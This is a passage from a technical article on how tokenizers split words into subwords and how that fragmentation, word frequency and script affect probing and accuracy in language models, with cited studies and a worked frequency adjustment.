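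Less splitting also doesn't guarantee a better model. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), which studies Nepali written in Latin letters, Gemma 2's tokenizer kept 30.9% of lower-case words whole, compared with 19.0–22.4% for the other tokenizers. But of the three models trained on this text, Gemma 2 was the worst at predicting it and at matching the reference answers.

### Letters split into bytes

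Computers usually store text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and two to four bytes for characters in other scripts. If a vocabulary has no entry for a character, the tokenizer may split that character into bytes. Gubler found that GPT-2's tokens cover an average of 1.7 bytes of Hindi text. Hindi letters take three bytes each, so the average token holds little more than half a letter. Gemma 3's tokens average 9.3 bytes, or about three letters.

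When a tokenizer splits a letter into bytes, the last subword can contain almost no information of its own. In UTF-8, the letter for "k" is the bytes E0 A4 95 in Hindi, E0 A6 95 in Bengali and E0 AC 95 in Odia. A tokenizer that splits all three letters into single bytes gives them the same last token, 95. That token's starting vector doesn't identify the letter or even the script, so attention has to bring in the earlier bytes before the model can recognize the letter, let alone the word.

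### Languages written without spaces

Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, and Thai uses them between phrases. Such text has to be divided into words before a word's last subword can be identified, and there is often more than one reasonable division. For example, 北京大学 (Peking University) can be one word or two, 北京 (Beijing) and 大学 (university). A probe for the first word reads the token containing 学 if the name is one word, and the token containing 京 if it is two.

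Tokens can also cross word boundaries, because a pattern that cuts English text at spaces may leave a run of Chinese characters in one chunk. Gubler reports 0.67 tokens per Chinese character for Kimi K2, or about 1.5 characters per token, and 0.37 tokens per Thai character for Gemma 3, or about 2.7 characters per token. At these averages, some tokens probably contain the end of one word and the start of the next.

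Ács and colleagues avoided this by taking words from text that annotators had already divided and tokenizing each word separately. This gives clean boundaries, but the model may receive different tokens than it would in ordinary text. Researchers can instead tokenize the whole sentence, match the words to the tokens afterwards, and report how many last tokens cross a word boundary. They should also calculate the score without those words, since their last tokens already contain part of the next word.

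### Three explanations for a lower score

Suppose a probe correctly classifies 90% of unsplit words but 70% of words split into three tokens. Longer words take more layers to assemble, so a probe at a fixed layer may read them too early. The split words may also have appeared less often in training, so the model learned less about them. Or the splits may fall inside stems and endings, so no token matches a meaningful part of the word.

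Comparing existing models is a weak way to choose between these explanations because models with different vocabularies usually differ in their training text too. The number of vocabularies can also be small. The ten models in *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025), a study of English and Bengali, use only four between them. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative.

| Experiment | If assembly needs more layers | If the model has seen the word less | If cuts hide morpheme boundaries |
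|---|---|---|---|
| Probe deeper layers | The gap closes | The gap remains | Some of the gap probably remains |
| Split the same word into more pieces | The score falls at a fixed early layer | No change | The change depends on where the cuts fall |
| Move the cut but keep the number of pieces | No change | No change | The score is higher for cuts at boundaries |
| Compare common and rare words with equally many pieces | No change | The score is lower for rare words | No change, if the cuts are equally good |

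The third experiment needs many words, because moving a cut also changes which tokens the model has to combine. Busigin and Pinter report failures on "show + n" and "advance + d", which are cut at morpheme boundaries, and successes on "sh + own" and "ad + vanced", which are not. These are extreme examples, but they show that a cut at a morpheme boundary can still be hard for a model. A fair test would match the pieces for length and frequency.

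Other evidence favours splitting words at morpheme boundaries but doesn't isolate the effect of doing so. Garí Soler and colleagues cite Bostrom and Durrett, who found that a tokenizer whose pieces fit morphemes better also gave better results on question answering and named entities, but the two tokenizers they compared required separately trained models. Garí Soler and colleagues also cite FLOTA, which looks for the longest available pieces and needs no retraining. It matched morphemes better than the default tokenizers and improved topic classification, but it sometimes drops part of a word, so it changes more than where words are split.

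### The same text in different tokens

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried the second experiment in the table on whole models in *Broken Tokens?*. They gave three instruction-tuned models the same prompts split into normal tokens, randomly chosen smaller pieces, and single characters. The words and their frequency in training stay the same, so any drop in performance must come from the new splits.

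Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B kept an average of 93.4% of its normal score when text was split randomly and 90.8% when it was split into single characters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. These averages make the weaker models look more robust than they are, because a model can score points on multiple-choice tests by guessing. On the science test ARC-C, OLMo fell from 77.0% to 32.4% with single characters, which counts as keeping 42% of its score even though guessing among four options would score about 25%.

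WikidataQA, a test with short factual answers, is closer to recalling facts about an entity.

| Model | Normal tokens | Random smaller pieces | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2% | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 66.2% | 60.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.2% | 44.4% | 41.0% |

Extra splits can therefore lower factual accuracy even when word frequency is the same, and the size of the loss varies greatly between models. But the researchers split the entire prompt, so some of the loss may come from splitting the question rather than the name. Splitting only the name and leaving the question in its normal tokens could test this.

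A model's hidden states can also contain more than its output shows, so a probe might find the right meaning even when the answer is unreadable. Before instruction tuning, models given text split into single characters wrote badly misspelled text. When someone who likes to host guests asked for a recipe, one such model gave a garbled reply that was still recognizably about having guests at home. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models treat the unusual tokens as spelling mistakes and imitate them.

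More splitting can help with some tasks. Grouping digits in threes from the right instead of the left raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting the input into single characters raised its accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. Split words therefore won't necessarily have lower probe scores for every property, least of all for spelling.

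### Under-served scripts

Comparing translations of the same text avoids having to define a word. Mehta and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokenizer to count the tokens in each of 111 languages, then divided each count by the English count. Nearly all the languages needed 0.9 to 1.3 times as many characters as English, but some needed nine or ten times as many tokens. The last column below gives the model's accuracy on Belebele, a reading test with four options per question. Qwen3 doesn't officially support the last three languages.

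| Language | Tokens relative to English | Reading accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 2.13 | 93.9% |
| Hindi | 4.46 | 80.9% |
| Gujarati | 6.80 | 79.6% |
| Burmese | 9.02 | 76.0% |
| Odia | 9.79 | 81.9% |
| Amharic | 4.12 | 53.7% |
| Māori | 2.33 | 43.7% |
| Southern Sotho | 2.20 | 34.5% |

Odia takes more than four times as many tokens as Māori, yet the model is nearly twice as accurate on Odia. Hungarian and Māori are split about equally, but their scores differ by 50 points. Exposure to a language during training seems to matter more for this test than fragmentation. Fragmentation may still have some effect, since Hungarian has the highest score and the lowest token ratio of the supported languages in the table.

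Mehta and colleagues searched for readable beginnings, middles and endings of words. Beginnings, such as the "Lay" in "Layla", tended to appear first in languages from English to Gujarati. In low-resource languages, at least a third of the whole words they tested never became readable, and smaller models did much worse. These words are both rare and heavily split, so it is unclear whether rarity or splitting causes the failures.

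Probe results for the same entity can also be hard to compare across languages. If a probe finds Marie Curie's profession at her English name but not at her Odia one, the model may not connect the Odia spelling with her, or it may do so in a later layer than the one probed. Asking the model for her profession in Odia helps to distinguish these cases. If it answers correctly, the fact is available from that spelling, and the researcher should try later layers and positions before concluding that the model lacks the fact.

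### Giving a split word its own token

Another way to study fragmentation is to remove it. Kaplan and colleagues added whole words to Llama2-7B's vocabulary, using the model's own last-subword states as a starting point. For each word, they took the hidden state from the earliest layer where the model could repeat the word. They then converted it into a starting vector with a map T, fitted on the existing vocabulary:

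T = argmin Σ ‖T h(v) − e(v)‖², with TᵀT = I

Here h(v) is the hidden state of vocabulary entry v at that layer, and e(v) is its starting vector. The condition on T allows only rotations and reflections, so the map can't stretch or discard any part of the state. A second map gave each word an output vector, and a short training run refined the new vectors while the rest of the model stayed fixed.

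On Arabic Wikipedia, the model correctly predicted the new tokens 40.2% of the time with last-subword vectors, but only 11.7% of the time with vectors made by averaging those of the word's pieces. The original model predicted the first piece of the same words 41.3% of the time, so replacing several tokens with one lowered accuracy only slightly. Accuracy on all Arabic words was 53.5% before the change, 53.2% with the last-subword vectors and 21.1% with the averages.

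This is good evidence that the last-subword state can stand in for a whole word, but only for words the model could already repeat. These were about 700 of the 4,400 Arabic words tested, all of which appeared at least 50 times in the test text. The poor result for averaging isn't evidence against averaging hidden states in a probe, because these averages used vectors from before the first layer, when the model hasn't yet combined the pieces.

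Results in other languages are more mixed. Mehta and colleagues found that last-subword vectors worked better than averages in most languages with non-Latin scripts, while averages worked best in languages with Latin script. Their FragMend method adds readable parts of words as well as whole words. It saved more tokens than adding whole words alone, but it also reduced Qwen3's reading accuracy more in Odia and Burmese. In Odia, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.0% with whole words and 63.0% with FragMend. In Burmese, it fell from 76.0% to 72.8% and 61.6%, respectively. Mehta and colleagues call the losses in these languages minor, which fits their topic-classification results better than these reading results.

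A vector good enough for repeating a word may thus be less useful for understanding a passage. The new tokens can also disrupt how other words are split, which may explain part of the loss. In the paper's example, adding "elop" to a vocabulary splits "development" into four pieces ("de + v + elop + ment") instead of three ("deve + lop + ment").

### Reporting accuracy at equal word frequency

When a probe's accuracy is reported by number of pieces, word frequency needs to be held fixed, because words the tokenizer leaves whole can be far more common than words it splits. Among the nouns with one meaning in Garí Soler and colleagues' dataset, words in pairs that BERT's tokenizer leaves whole are on average about 160 times as frequent as words in pairs where it splits both. They made a second version using only words from a narrow frequency range, which reduced the difference to a factor of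 about four but cut the number of noun pairs from 67,500 to 13,175.

A simple method is to sort the test words into frequency bands, calculate accuracy in each band, and average the bands with the same weights for every number of pieces:

adjusted accuracy(k) = Σ w_b × accuracy(k, b)

Here k is the number of pieces, b is the frequency band, and the weights w_b add up to one. The following figures are invented. Each row covers 1,000 test words, and each cell gives the accuracy and the number of words. The three bands have equal weight.

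| Pieces | Common words | Middle band | Rare words | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 92% (700) | 84% (250) | 70% (50) | 88.9% | 82.0% |
| Two | 91% (200) | 82% (400) | 68% (400) | 78.2% | 80.3% |
| Three or more | 86% (50) | 76% (250) | 60% (700) | 65.3% | 74.0% |

Without the adjustment for word frequency, words split into three or more pieces seem to do 24 points worse than unsplit words. At equal frequency the gap is 8 points, so about two thirds of the original gap came from frequency. The gap between unsplit words and words split into two pieces shrinks from 11 points to less than 2.

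The small cells determine how far these figures can be trusted. The standard error of an adjusted accuracy is

SE(k) = √(Σ w_b² a_b (1 − a_b) / n_b)

where a_b is the accuracy in a band and n_b is the number of words in it. For unsplit words it is 2.3 points, mostly because only 50 of them are rare. The 8-point gap has a standard error of about 3 points, so it is probably real, while the gap of less than 2 points could easily be chance. If a cell is empty, the comparison should leave out that band for every number of pieces.

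Frequencies should come from the model's training text where it is public, since counts from other sources may rank words differently. The probe's training set should contain enough words with each number of pieces, or the probe will mainly learn to read unsplit ones. The adjusted accuracy should also be calculated at every layer. If three-piece words reach the accuracy of unsplit words a few layers later, the gap came from reading them at too early a layer. If they never do, splitting the same words at different points would test whether poorly placed cuts are the cause.
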